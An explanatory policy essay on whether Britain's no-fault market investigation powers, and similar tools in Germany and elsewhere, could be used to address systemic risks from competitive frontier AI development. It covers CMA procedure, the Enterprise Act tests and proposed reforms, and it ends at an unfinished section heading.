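# Could No-Fault Market Investigation Powers Address Systemic Risks from Frontier AI Development?

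## Market investigations and frontier AI risk: the background

A market investigation is an in-depth inquiry into a whole market that can end in binding orders without any finding that a firm broke the law. Britain has the most developed version. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition and consumer regulator, can examine how an industry works, decide that something about it harms competition, and order firms to change what they do or, in the extreme case, sell part of their business. The Competition Commission, which held the power before the CMA, used it to break up the airport company BAA (Paul, Weiss, 2026). A later investigation into retail banking led to "open banking", under which large banks must let customers share their account data with rival services.

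Could a power of this kind reach the companies that train the most capable AI models? Suppose the CMA found that each company had shortened its safety testing because it feared a rival would release first, but that none had colluded or broken a rule. The CMA would need to know whether it could still order all of them to run a common set of tests before release, or to wait a fixed number of weeks between finishing a model and selling it.

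Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that competition gives AI companies a reason to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work, and that outsiders can hardly check for this because the companies disclose so little about how they test. New legislation could address this, but the British government's programme for 2026 contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a summary for technology lawyers. Anyone who wants binding duties in Britain soon therefore has reason to look at the powers regulators already hold.

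### Three tools of competition law

Competition authorities usually enforce bans on cartels and abuse of dominance and review mergers. In some countries, they can also conduct market investigations. In the UK, the bans come from the Competition Act 1998, while merger control and market investigations come from the Enterprise Act 2002, according to the government's consultation paper *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026).

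| Tool | What the authority must prove | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on cartels and abuse of dominance | Firms made an anticompetitive agreement, or a dominant firm abused its position | Fine the firms and order them to stop |
| Merger control | A merger has substantially lessened competition, or more likely than not will | Block or unwind the deal, or attach conditions |
| Market investigation | Some feature of a market more likely than not harms competition | Issue orders to firms in the market, up to a forced sale, but no fine for past conduct |

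The bans apply only where a particular firm is at fault. Developers who hurry because their rivals hurry are competing, which is what competition law exists to encourage, and an agreement among them to slow down could itself breach the ban on cartels. Abuse of dominance requires a dominant firm, and a market with several close rivals may not have one. Merger control applies only when one business gains control of another, or at least "material influence" over its policy, so it does not cover a company that trains a model by itself and releases it too early.

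A market investigation requires neither a merger nor wrongdoing by a firm. The CMA has to show that a "feature" of the market, meaning its structure or the conduct of its sellers or buyers, harms competition. This test is hard to apply to AI safety because a dangerous model could injure many people without reducing competition between developers.

Since January 2025 the CMA has run a separate regime for large digital firms under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. This regime also lets it set rules of conduct without proving an infringement, but only for a firm it has first designated as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. A market investigation can cover a whole industry, including small firms.

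### A British market investigation, stage by stage

The full process has two rounds of inquiry, run by different people. The first is the market study. Under guidance the CMA (2026) issued on 3 February, its Board opens a study by publishing a notice, after which its staff can compel firms to hand over information. The study can last up to 12 months. At the end the CMA cannot issue orders, but it can advise government or business, accept binding promises from firms (known as undertakings), or refer the market for a full investigation.

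A study of private dentistry was at this stage in late 2026. *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) reported interim findings in November, eight months after the launch. Patients often cannot tell whether a treatment was necessary, even after they have had it, and practices already near capacity have little reason to cut prices. Charges at the large dental groups rose by an estimated 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. In an ordinary example of no-fault reasoning, Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, called the problems systemic, "rather than a judgement on individual dental professionals". Many of the proposed remedies, such as training and keeping more dentists, would fall to governments, although Cardell added that price controls might be needed if governments did not step in.

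The CMA can refer a market for a full investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of the market harms competition. Even then, its policy is to do so only if the suspected problem is big enough to justify the burden, no other power would suit better, and there is a reasonable chance of finding workable remedies. It must first consult those whose interests the reference would substantially affect. It can also refer a market without doing a market study first, as it did with the mobile radio network that the emergency services use. Eight sector regulators, including those for energy and communications, can also make references, and ministers hold a reserve power to do so. Ministers can also intervene in a case on national security grounds. This is currently the only public interest ground available, though the Secretary of State can add others by order.

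Closing a market study without a reference gives the industry some protection, because the CMA then cannot refer the same matter for two years unless circumstances change materially.

After a reference, the decision passes to an independent panel. The panel's chair picks an inquiry group, usually of three or four members, from a pool of 28 people with backgrounds in economics, law, finance and industry. The CMA's Board may send the group an advisory steer but has no vote on the outcome, so the people who suspected a problem do not decide whether it exists. A finding against the market needs a two-thirds majority, which means two members out of three or three out of four.

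The group normally begins by publishing a statement of the issues it plans to explore, unless an earlier study has already identified them. It then gathers evidence, using powers of compulsion where necessary, and may hold hearings. It publishes its provisional findings in an interim report, usually with the remedies it is considering, and gives the main parties at least 21 days to respond. The final report is due within 18 months of the reference, though the group can extend this deadline by up to six months for special reasons. The group does not start by presuming that anything is wrong, and some investigations end without an adverse finding, as the one into films on pay television did in 2012.

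If the report finds harm, the CMA has six months, or ten with an extension, to put its remedies into effect by making an order or accepting undertakings from the firms. Under the February guidance, a new order will normally have an expiry date.

Anyone aggrieved by the decision has two months from notification of the final report to challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it asks whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made. It can quash a decision that fails this test and send it back, but it does not retake the decision itself.

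The limits add up to 36 months for the longest study and investigation, or 46 months including the time for putting remedies in place. This probably explains why the CMA's *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) gives a figure of up to three years, while the UK government says that a study and investigation together can take more than three. A challenge in the tribunal can add to the total. Developers replace their leading models several times in such a period, so an order drafted around one generation of models could easily arrive when a much later one is in use. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) announced a Competition Reform Bill that would shorten most reviews to between 18 and 24 months.

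### Frontier AI, evaluation and systemic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train them. The boundary moves as models improve, which makes legal orders hard to draft. An order has to name the firms or products it binds, and a description that fits the frontier today may cover a cheap and unremarkable model two years later.

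Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. An evaluator might measure how far a model can help a novice with a step in making a pathogen, or test whether it can break into a computer network built for the purpose. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and outside evaluators often work under contract to the company whose model they are testing. Kierans and colleagues complain that verifying safety therefore falls largely to the companies and their contractors.

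Systemic risk is the hardest of the three terms, because it already has a legal meaning in AI and an older one in finance. The EU's AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

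Under the Act's rough numerical test, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as its autonomy or its market position, where 10,000 registered business users in the EU are enough to create a presumption of high impact. Kierans and colleagues contrast this with the Act's separate category of "high-risk" systems, which depends on use. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk because of what employers do with it, whereas the general-purpose model underneath may pose a systemic risk because of what it can do. In their view, that risk can arise during training, before anyone has deployed the model.

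In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others, through loans, shared investments or panic, until the financial system stops lending and making payments. The risk is systemic because firms are connected. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a single model can carry systemic risk even if every other developer is careful and solvent.

The difference between the two meanings of systemic risk matters for a power that works on markets. A bank regulator who worries about contagion is concerned with how firms affect one another, which is roughly what a market investigation examines. A dangerous model appears to be a problem with one product, and it becomes a market problem only if something in the market, such as pressure to release early, makes dangerous models more likely. For frontier AI, the useful part common to both meanings is a risk of large-scale harm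 that spreads well beyond a model's developer and its customers.

### The CMA's work on AI

The CMA's main steps on AI have concerned competition and consumer protection, and none was a market investigation into safety. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, countries with broadly similar regimes include Denmark, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Italy and South Africa. It is less certain whether any of their authorities has attempted a market investigation into AI safety.

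In May 2023 the CMA began reviewing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, and it published reports in September 2023 and April 2024. The CMA's main concern was that a few large technology companies might come to control the inputs that developers need, or might use partnerships with developers to entrench their position. It chose at the outset to focus on competition and consumer protection, and left safety, along with copyright and privacy, largely to government and other regulators. It also checked whether several partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers counted as mergers.

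The CMA has come closest to frontier AI with its full market investigation power in an inquiry into cloud services, the rented computing on which many developers train and run their models. In 2025, the inquiry group found harm to competition. It issued no orders but recommended that the CMA consider using its digital markets powers, which would require a further investigation before any firm had to change its conduct. An investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming ended the same way, so an adverse finding does not necessarily lead straight to a binding order.

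The most recent work concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In guidance issued earlier in 2026, the CMA told businesses that ordinary consumer law applies to agents. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) disclosed that it had spent several weeks in talks with the company and that Meta had made its terms fairer as a result. It also told suppliers to make their customers' "safety, security and interests" central to design because, it said, suppliers will always know far more than customers about how an agent works and what may go wrong.

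That is a kind of safety duty, and the CMA secured changes before the product went on sale. But it protects the person who signs up. Consumer law offers little to someone whose hospital loses its computer systems to an attack that a model made possible, because they may never have used the model or heard of the company that trained it.

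## Why a regulator may intervene when no law has been broken

A market investigation can cost a firm money, or even part of its business, although the firm obeyed the law. The argument for allowing this has four premises:

1. People can suffer harm in a market where every firm acts lawfully.
2. Prohibitions cannot remove that harm, because they need an infringer.
3. An order that looks forward, and carries no fine, damages or stigma, does not need blame to justify it.
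4. Such an order does need proof of harm and a remedy in proportion to it.

### Harm without an offender

Suppose an island has two petrol stations. Each sells 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 20p a litre, so each earns £200 a day. If one cuts its price by 5p a litre, it takes 500 litres of sales from its rival on the first day and earns £225. The rival sees the new price on the roadside sign and matches it by the next morning. If total sales stay the same, each station then earns 15p a litre on 1,000 litres, or £150 a day. The first station has gained £25 once and earns £50 a day less from then on. Both owners can work this out without speaking to each other, so neither cuts its price, and drivers keep paying the higher one.

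Economists use the term "tacit collusion" for conduct that closely resembles a cartel but involves no agreement (Petit and Henry, *Why the EU Merger Regulation Should Not Enjoy a Monopoly over Tacit Collusion*). It arises from conditions the firms have to accept, such as few sellers, visible prices and barriers that keep new sellers out.

Customers who cannot compare offers may also pay too much, even when there are many sellers and all of them describe their prices truthfully. Suppose ten banks each describe their overdraft charges in a different way. A bank that simplified its price list would gain little, because customers still could not compare it with the other banks' lists.

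Critics object that intervention in such markets punishes success, since a high profit or a large market share may be the reward for doing something better. If one of the station owners had found a cheaper supplier, part of the 20p would be a return on that effort, and an order that took it away would discourage other owners from looking. This is a good argument against treating high profits as proof of harm, but a weaker one against an inquiry that has to identify a cause. *New Competition Tool* (2020), a legal study by Whish for the European Commission, explains that the CMA must find a feature that harms competition before it considers a remedy, and may then consider how the remedy would affect benefits that customers already enjoy. Some cases will stay hard, since a market with few sellers can have both lower costs and weaker competition.

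### What prohibitions miss

A ban on cartels does not help the island's drivers, because the station owners never made an agreement. If neither station is dominant, a ban on abuse of dominance does not help them either.

In 2020 the economists Massimo Motta and Martin Peitz examined such problems for the European Commission, which was considering a market investigation power of its own. The later book version, *Intervention Triggers and Underlying Theories of Harm* (Motta, Peitz and Schweitzer, 2021), covers markets with no dominant firm, markets where a firm is dominant but the EU's ban on abuse does not apply or does not work well, and markets where a firm may become dominant. For each it gives "theories of harm", meaning reasons why a feature of the market, or conduct in it, would leave consumers worse off than in a relevant alternative. The petrol stations are an example from a market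 with no dominant firm.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment for a possible New Competition Tool* gives two further examples. The existing rules cannot tackle a company that has market power, but is not dominant, when it tries to monopolise its market. They can address a dominant company that extends its position into several neighbouring markets at once, but not in the most effective way.

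Motta and colleagues also recommend simple "intervention triggers", or signs that would justify opening an investigation, after which the authority would look for the harm itself. They reject the idea that the tool is mainly for digital markets. Motta, Peitz and Schweitzer's *Market Investigations* (2022), which contains their chapter, lists features that can stop a market from working properly even without misconduct. These include the cost of switching supplier, biases in how customers choose, and network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. But the harm in this analysis falls on consumers and comes from a competition problem, so protecting people who never buy anything in the market would need a further argument.

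In its response to the consultation, *A New Competition Tool* (2020), the telecoms company Telefónica argued that if antitrust law could not deal with digital platforms, the Commission should fix it before adding a new layer of supervision. Telefónica also objected that the Commission had not clearly identified the gaps in the law.

This seems right for some gaps. If a firm can do damage before it counts as dominant, lawmakers could lower the threshold for dominance. Tacit collusion is harder to ban. The law would have to make it an offence for a station owner to respond rationally to the rival's posted price, and a court would have to order the owner to set prices as if the rival did not exist. An authority that can change the market has other options, such as making it easier for a third station to open.

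Britain made a similar point in a paper for the OECD (2015), which said that market investigations partly serve to close an "oligopoly enforcement gap" in markets with few sellers. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness also recommended such a tool for markets with tacit collusion and for markets where consumers are more likely to need protection, according to the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2025). By then, the Commission had merged its own plan into a law on large digital platforms.

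### Orders without blame

Defenders of no-fault powers see orders to firms as similar to a lower speed limit, since a government that lowers the limit does not accuse people who drove faster before. Whish points out that an adverse finding in a British market investigation does not make the firms guilty of wrongdoing, and that the law gives no compensation to anyone the market harmed. The process is also inquisitorial, so the inquiry group looks for the facts itself and there is no accused.

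This works well for the banks. An order to describe overdraft charges in a common format costs each of them something, but few people would call it a punishment. A forced sale is harder to distinguish from a punishment, because one that loses £100 million costs shareholders as much as a £100 million fine, whether or not the regulator thinks they did anything wrong. This objection also applies in Germany, where the competition authority has a no-fault power that extends to splitting up a company. *Germany's New Competition Tool* (Franck and Peitz, 2024) defends that power as an appropriate supplement to antitrust law.

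One reply is that an owner forced to sell a business keeps the proceeds. If the business is worth £1 billion to its owner and sells for £900 million, the owner loses £100 million, and part of that may be profit that existed only because competition was weak. But buyers who know that the owner has to sell may offer too little. The investigation also has costs, which Compass Lexecon notes weigh proportionately much more on smaller businesses. The absence of blame explains why nobody has to prove an offence, but it does not reduce the burden, so a forced sale still needs a much better justification than an order to publish a price list.

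### Proof of harm and a proportionate remedy

That justification has to come from the evidence of harm and the choice of remedy, since no definition of an offence limits what the authority can do. Taking down the island's roadside signs would make it harder for the owners to match each other's prices, but also harder for drivers to compare them. A forced sale would achieve nothing, because each owner has only one station and a new owner would face the same incentives. Helping a new competitor enter looks better, if the island has room for one. For the banks, a common format addresses the cause directly and costs little.

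Opponents say that the power will discourage investment even if authorities choose remedies carefully. A company can ask its lawyers whether a plan breaks the law, but they cannot easily predict whether a regulator will decide in eight years that the market as a whole works badly. Copenhagen Economics' *Market Investigation Tools* (2026) reports that critics consider such tools unnecessary given competition law and sector regulation, and complain that they create uncertainty and burden businesses with years of investigation.

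Defenders can answer that a closed market also discourages investment by firms that want to enter it. Which effect is larger will vary by market. ICLE, an American research centre that is sceptical of these powers, concludes from British experience that their merits depend mainly on how the law defines them and whether authorities respect the limits. The UK government accepts that remedies can burden firms heavily and that their benefits may fade as markets change. In January 2026 it proposed that the CMA review future remedies at least once every ten years.

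An investigation's proportionality is also easier to judge afterwards, because an authority cannot know at the start whether it will end in serious intervention. Compass Lexecon observes that long investigations have seemed justified when serious intervention followed and excessive when little did.

Another objection is that the demand for proof is too strict. Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, argues that competition authorities dealing with AI and other new technologies should apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is not normally a reason to do nothing. An authority could give more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm than to evidence that no such harm will occur. It would accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers, and act in steps, learning as it went. Lianos is concerned with harm to competition, but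 the argument seems at least as strong for physical harm. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident costing £50 billion, the expected loss is £5 billion, yet an authority that had to show the accident was more likely than not could do nothing.

However, requiring proof protects innocent firms. If an authority can act on a one-in-ten chance of harm, nine in ten of the firms subject to its orders may bear the burden needlessly. That may be acceptable for a two-week test, but it would be much harder to accept for a forced sale. Precaution therefore makes most sense when the order imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, and the harm it aims to prevent would be serious and hard to reverse.

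### The American proposals

American reformers tried to replace much of the proof with market-share thresholds. In 1968 President Johnson's task force, led by Phil Neal of the University of Chicago Law School, drafted a Concentrated Industries Act. It would have covered large industries in which four or fewer firms had held at least 70% of sales for most of a decade. Courts would have broken up the leading firms until none had more than 12%, without proof that any of them had behaved badly. Robert Bork, a task force member who later became a leading critic of antitrust intervention, dissented.

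Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, which he introduced in 1972, would have made the mere possession of monopoly power unlawful. The bill presumed such power in any of three situations:

- Four or fewer firms made at least half the sales in a market.
- Rivals had not competed substantially on price for three years in a row out of the last five.
- A company had earned more than 15% on its net worth, after tax, for five years in a row out of the last seven.

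Under Hart's bill, a company could defend itself by showing that its power came only from lawful patents, or that a break-up would sacrifice substantial economies of scale. A national commission that reported to President Carter in 1979 was more cautious than the bill. It wanted Congress to consider allowing action against lasting monopoly power without proof of bad conduct.

None of these proposals became law. Johnson did not take up the Neal Report, and a task force led by the economist George Stigler advised Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, against a general programme of break-ups. Hart's bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. Economists were also losing confidence in the idea behind both proposals. Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that large firms in concentrated industries might earn high profits because their costs were lower, in which case breaking them up could raise prices.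 This was a serious problem for the proposals, which inferred harm from market shares and profits. After 1980 the Reagan administration had little interest in reviving them.

Hart's bill also gave up an advantage of the British approach, because it made a company a lawbreaker even without bad conduct. In Britain a high market share may be a reason to investigate, but the inquiry group must still find out whether it causes any harm.

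### From the public interest to competition

What counts as harm has changed since Parliament created the British power. In April 1948 Harold Wilson, then the minister responsible for trade, introduced the bill that set up the Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission, the ancestor of today's CMA panel. Britain had few prohibitions on anti-competitive conduct at the time. Hansard's *Monopoly Inquiry and Control Bill* records Wilson's explanation that the courts would refuse to enforce a contract in restraint of trade, but the contract was not illegal. He recalled asking for tenders for immersion heaters and getting 12 back at the same price, to the nearest halfpenny.

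Wilson said a monopoly "is neither good nor bad in itself". He thought that Imperial Chemical Industries, for example, might gain great technical advantages from its size and also have the power to harm its customers. So rather than ban monopolies, he proposed that the commission investigate case by case, wherever one supplier, or several acting together, accounted for at least a third of the goods in question. It could also look at "price leadership", where other firms always follow one firm's price without any arrangement to do so, as in the petrol station problem. Inquiries under a 1919 Act had produced 33 reports and no sanctions, so Wilson wanted ministers to be able to make orders, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

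The commission was to judge whether a practice harmed "the public interest". Wilson told MPs that the government had tried to define the phrase and failed. His own first test was whether a practice made it harder to sell British goods abroad. He would also ask whether consumers would get more goods more cheaply, whether people could enter the trade they liked, and whether industry would go to the areas that needed it. By July the bill did contain a definition, and Hansard (1948) records the House of Lords widening it to cover the quality of goods as well as their type.

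Some critics feared that a hostile House of Commons would victimise particular industries. Wilson answered that the elected House must have the last word on the public interest. In practice, the commission's slowness drew more complaints. Hansard's *Monopolies Commission* records that, about four years after the commission began work, a member of the government that had passed the Act called its practical operation "a very great disappointment".

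The *Fair Trading Act 1973* kept the test broad by requiring the commission to consider "all matters which appear to them in the particular circumstances to be relevant". It also listed aims to bear in mind, including competition, the price and quality of goods, new techniques, exports, and a balanced spread of industry and jobs across the country.

Safety was not on the list, but the commission could have treated it as relevant. If the Act were still in force, an inquiry into AI developers could consider injuries to outsiders without first linking them to competition. It would need a "monopoly situation" to investigate, but a single company with a quarter of the British market would be enough. An order could cover what a foreign company did abroad, as long as the company carried on business in the United Kingdom. Only ministers could make the order, not the commission, and the most drastic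 orders, such as breaking up a business, needed a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

The Enterprise Act 2002 replaced the public interest test with a competition test and took most of the decisions away from ministers. The policy paper that preceded it, the UK Government's *A World Class Competition Regime* (2001), argued that vigorous competition gets consumers a good deal and drives innovation and productivity. An announcement a month before the paper, reproduced in UKPOL's *Enterprise for All* (2001), had promised the competition authorities more independence in their investigations.

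A narrower test suits an independent authority. Voters can hold a minister to account for protecting jobs in one town when that raises prices everywhere else. An unelected panel has a weaker claim to make that choice, and firms would struggle to predict its decisions. Economists and lawyers can argue from evidence about the narrower question of whether a feature of a market harms competition, and a court can review the answer. Even with that limit, *Market Investigations for Digital Platforms* (2022) warns that such a powerful tool needs strong safeguards against politicisation.

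National security is the only public interest ground left to ministers, so a minister would probably need to add a new one before an inquiry could act on AI safety for its own sake.

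## The legal tests for intervention in Britain and abroad

The *Enterprise Act 2002* defines most of the terms that a British inquiry group must apply, and these definitions largely determine which problems the market investigation power covers.

### The British test

The test is whether a feature of a market, or several features together, "prevents, restricts or distorts competition" in buying or selling goods or services in the United Kingdom. The CMA can refer a market for investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect this, but the inquiry group must be satisfied that it is more likely than not.

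Section 131 of the Act recognises three kinds of feature:

- the structure of the market, such as the number of sellers or the cost of entry
- the conduct of any firm that sells or buys in the market, even if the conduct takes place in another market
- the conduct of those firms' customers, so far as it relates to the market

Conduct includes a failure to act, whether or not it is intentional. If banks don't mention their cheaper accounts and customers never look for them, both failures can be features of the market.

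When the suspected feature is conduct, the CMA can refer several markets together. It could, for example, investigate the same renewal clause in gym memberships and phone contracts. The Act also covers the British part of an international market, so the CMA can investigate a market that includes a firm based in California.

An "adverse effect on competition" exists when a feature prevents, restricts or distorts competition. This repeats the reference test, and the Act does not define competition. The Competition Commission's 2013 guidelines supplied a benchmark by comparing the market with a "well-functioning" one, which generally meant the same market without the suspected features rather than a perfectly competitive one. The group therefore has to explain how each feature weakens rivalry, for instance by keeping new firms out, helping existing ones coordinate, or discouraging customers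 from switching.

The CMA's funerals investigation, which ended in December 2020, applied this test to quality as well as price. Bereaved people rarely compared funeral directors, and those who tried had trouble finding comparable prices. Customers also could not see how well directors looked after the bodies in their care. A director who spent more on refrigeration would win few customers as a result, so competition did little to raise standards. The CMA found an adverse effect on competition and required directors to display standard price lists. It also recommended that governments set up an inspection system for the quality of care.

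Section 134 then lists the harms to customers that a remedy may address: higher prices, lower quality, less choice and less innovation. Customers include businesses and people who may buy in future, and they may be in a different British market from the one under investigation. For example, if card companies overcharge shops and the shops raise their prices, the shoppers' loss counts.

The list is nevertheless closed, and it does not include injury, pollution or unemployment. If a factory's smoke made its neighbours ill, that would not make them its customers. An inquiry group could use their illness as a reason for a remedy only by connecting it to the price, quality or choice of something that people buy, or to innovation in it.

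The group may aim a remedy at the harm to competition itself, so it does not have to prove a separate loss to customers before acting. It can order a remedy for customers' losses only if they result from harm to competition. Under the Act, it must seek as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable. It may weigh a benefit to customers against a remedy only if they would be unlikely to get that benefit without the feature that harms competition.

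### Ministers and the public interest

Ministers have a reserve power to refer a market when the CMA has decided not to or has taken unreasonably long to decide. The same competition test applies. Separately, sections 139 to 153 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* let the Secretary of State bring the public interest into a case.

The minister starts by giving the CMA an "intervention notice", which names the public interest consideration at stake. Under reforms that took effect in 2014, the case can then go to an inquiry group as either a "restricted" or a "full" reference. In a restricted reference, the group examines only competition, and the minister considers the public interest when choosing the remedy. In a full reference, the group also examines the public interest, with the help of outside experts, and the minister again makes the final choice of remedy.

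National security, which includes public security, is still the only ground in section 153. Both Houses of Parliament must approve an order adding another. The minister can intervene on a ground not yet on the list, provided he or she then takes steps to add it.

Ministers have quickly added grounds to the separate list for mergers. In September 2008, when Lloyds TSB agreed to rescue the bank HBOS, the government intervened on the ground of financial stability, and the order adding that ground took effect about five weeks later. The government added another ground in 2020 to cover public health emergencies. It counts 25 public interest merger cases since 2002, most of them about national security. No minister appears to have used the equivalent power in a market investigation, so there is no precedent for how an inquiry group would weigh the public interest against competition.

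A new ground of "AI safety" would let a minister weigh safety when responding to a competition problem, but would not allow an order where competition was working well. Even in a full reference, the group must find an adverse effect on competition before it decides whether the features responsible for it operate against the public interest. Restoring the free-standing public interest test of 1973 would probably need an Act of Parliament.

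### The proposed consumer test

Market studies already use a wider test than market investigations. In a study, the CMA considers whether something about the supply of goods or services may be harming consumers, and it need not connect the harm to competition.

In its January 2026 consultation, the UK government proposed merging the two procedures into a single "market review" and asked whether the consumer test should apply throughout. The CMA could then impose remedies for an "adverse effect on consumers".

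After 6 to 12 months of work on a review, the CMA would either publish its final recommendations or consult on a provisional finding of harm. For a fairly light remedy, such as making firms publish information, it would expect to finish within another six months. For a more intrusive remedy, such as a price control, it would consult again on the finding and the remedy, and take up to a year. The law would limit the whole review to 24 months, with an extension of up to six months in certain circumstances.

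The proposal is partly a response to the current requirement that the CMA choose between a study and an investigation before it can compel firms to provide information. The CMA may start a study and soon discover that only an investigation could solve the problem, or start an investigation when a study would have been enough.

The government gave three reasons for using one legal test:

1. The CMA could work faster if it did not have to move from one test to another.
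2. Firms could no longer argue that an issue the CMA examined early in a review was off limits when it came to remedies.
3. The CMA could act where consumers suffered material harm but the link between that harm and competition was open to dispute. If nobody dealt with such harm, the government argued, it could damage trust or fairness and eventually stop the market from working well.

The third reason would change the reach of the power most. Suppose ten insurers each charge new customers £200 for a policy that costs £250 to provide, and charge customers who renew £300. If half their customers renew, the insurers break even. They can say that they compete fiercely, since each sells to new customers at a loss. The CMA could answer that customers' failure to shop around distorts this competition, but the insurers could dispute that. Under a consumer test, the CMA could start from the £50 that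 renewing customers overpay.

Britain's financial regulator used its own powers to deal with a problem of this kind in home and motor insurance. Since January 2022 it has banned insurers from quoting renewing customers more than they would charge equivalent new ones. It did not need a market investigation, because Parliament had already made it responsible for protecting consumers.

The insurance example also shows a difficulty with the wider test. Customers who renew lose £50 each, but new customers gain £50. If harm is measured across all consumers, there may be none. If harm to one group is enough, the CMA could find an adverse effect in almost any market where some people pay more than others. A Bill would need to specify which measure applies, or leave the CMA and the courts to decide case by case.

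Private dentistry is a less artificial case, because around 60% of British patients pay privately for at least some of their dental care. Cardell reported in November 2026 that practices' commercial targets and incentives "may not operate in patients' best interests". Suppose a target leads a dentist to recommend a crown the patient does not need. Under the competition test, the CMA would have to show how the target, or the patient's inability to judge the advice, weakened competition between practices. It could probably do so, because patients who cannot recognise honest advice cannot choose a practice for it. The consumer test would let the CMA skip this step, but would affect the result less than in the insurance market.

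Critics of the wider test worry most about predictability. *Compete Overhaul*, a 2026 newsletter article for start-up founders, objects that the single review could combine the lower threshold of a market study with the remedies of a full investigation. It warns that founders and investors would find it harder to predict when the CMA might intervene, particularly in new sectors with few precedents. It also argues that using competition policy for broader social or economic goals would make that policy less effective.

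The objection about the threshold conflates what the CMA must prove with how strongly it must prove it. Consumer harm is broader than harm to competition, but the law could still require the CMA to show that such harm was more likely than not. The government said that evidential thresholds would stay in place. If the Bill instead allowed orders on "reasonable grounds to suspect" harm, the standard the consultation uses when describing a market study, the objection would be very strong.

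The concern about predictability is harder to answer. Decades of cases have narrowed the meaning of harm to competition but not of harm to consumers, so a company would have less guidance on whether its prices or contract terms might prompt intervention. But a firm whose customers are plainly worse off can avoid intervention when the link to competition is disputed, which is the problem the government wants to solve.

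The wording also leaves it unclear whether a consumer test would protect businesses. The consultation refers to harm to "consumers and businesses alike", but the part of the Act that governs market investigations defines a consumer as someone who receives or seeks goods or services outside any business of their own. The present competition test protects a small company that buys cloud computing. A consumer test that kept the present definition might protect that company only if its own customers were harmed too.

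Neither version clearly covers bystanders. A person injured by a product that somebody else bought is a consumer of other products, but not of that one. Basing the test on consumers rather than competition would remove one step of the proof, but the harm would still have to be tied to the supply of goods or services.

Earlier governments considered similar mergers of the two procedures, and most respondents wanted to keep them separate. The consumer group Which? was unconvinced this time too. In *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, its head of economics, McDonald, supported the government's aims but found too little evidence for several of the proposals.

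### The Competition Reform Bill

The government announced the Competition Reform Bill on 13 May 2026 without settling the legal test. Its summary promised quicker reviews, regular checks on old remedies and a new way of making decisions in place of the independent panel. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expected the Bill to follow the consultation in general, but its *Pushing ahead* described the choice between harm to consumers and harm to competition as a key issue still to be determined.

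In July, Mishcon de Reya still described the Bill as one the government intended to introduce. A change of prime minister put the legislative programme on hold, according to *Compete Overhaul*, and the new administration could alter the Bill or its priorities. After the change, the government was still analysing responses to the consultation. The 2002 competition test remains the law until Parliament changes it.

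### Germany's malfunctioning of competition

Germany adopted its no-fault power in November 2023, as section 32f of its Competition Act. The federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, must first carry out an inquiry into a sector. It can then issue a formal decision that there is "a significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition", and order remedies.

The law gives examples of what may cause such a malfunctioning:

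- the market power of a single supplier or buyer
- obstacles to entering or leaving a market, expanding in it or switching supplier
- uniform or coordinated behaviour
- control over supplies or customers that shuts rivals out

Section 32f is more specific about time than the British Act. A malfunctioning is "continuing" if it has lasted for three years, or has recurred during that period, and nothing suggests that it will more likely than not end within the next two years. This keeps the authority from intervening because of one bad year. It would also make the power hard to use in a market that changes as fast as frontier AI.

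The authority must also expect its other powers to be insufficient before it can use this tool. Its orders can bind only firms whose conduct and importance to the market's structure contribute substantially to the problem. These firms need not have broken the law, since a lawful contract or a strong position may be enough, but the test comes closer to individual responsibility than the British one does.

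The German wording puts less emphasis on customers. The authority looks at results such as prices, quality and choice when it assesses the market, but it only has to establish harm to competition, not a loss to consumers.

Most of the German authority's remedies would be familiar to the CMA. It can require firms to give access to data or networks, adopt common standards, change their contracts, or separate parts of a business in their accounts or organisation. It can order a sale only if the owner is dominant or has the special status that German law gives to a few very large digital companies. Even then, it must show that no milder remedy would be as effective.

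German law also partly addresses the complaint that an owner forced to sell will get a poor price. An auditor first values the business, and the owner need not accept less than half that value. If the business sells for less than the full value, the state pays the owner half the difference. For example, if the auditor valued the business at €1 billion and it sold for €800 million, the state would pay €100 million and the owner would receive €900 million in total.

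The Bundeskartellamt opened its first case under section 32f in March 2025, on the wholesale supply of fuel. An inquiry into refineries and wholesalers had raised concerns about the price assessments that specialist information services publish. Many wholesale contracts use these assessments to set prices. A company might be able to influence an assessment based on only a few trades. Seeing the same frequently published information can also make it easier for companies to collude tacitly, as the roadside signs did for the island's two petrol stations.

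### South Africa, Italy and the Nordic countries

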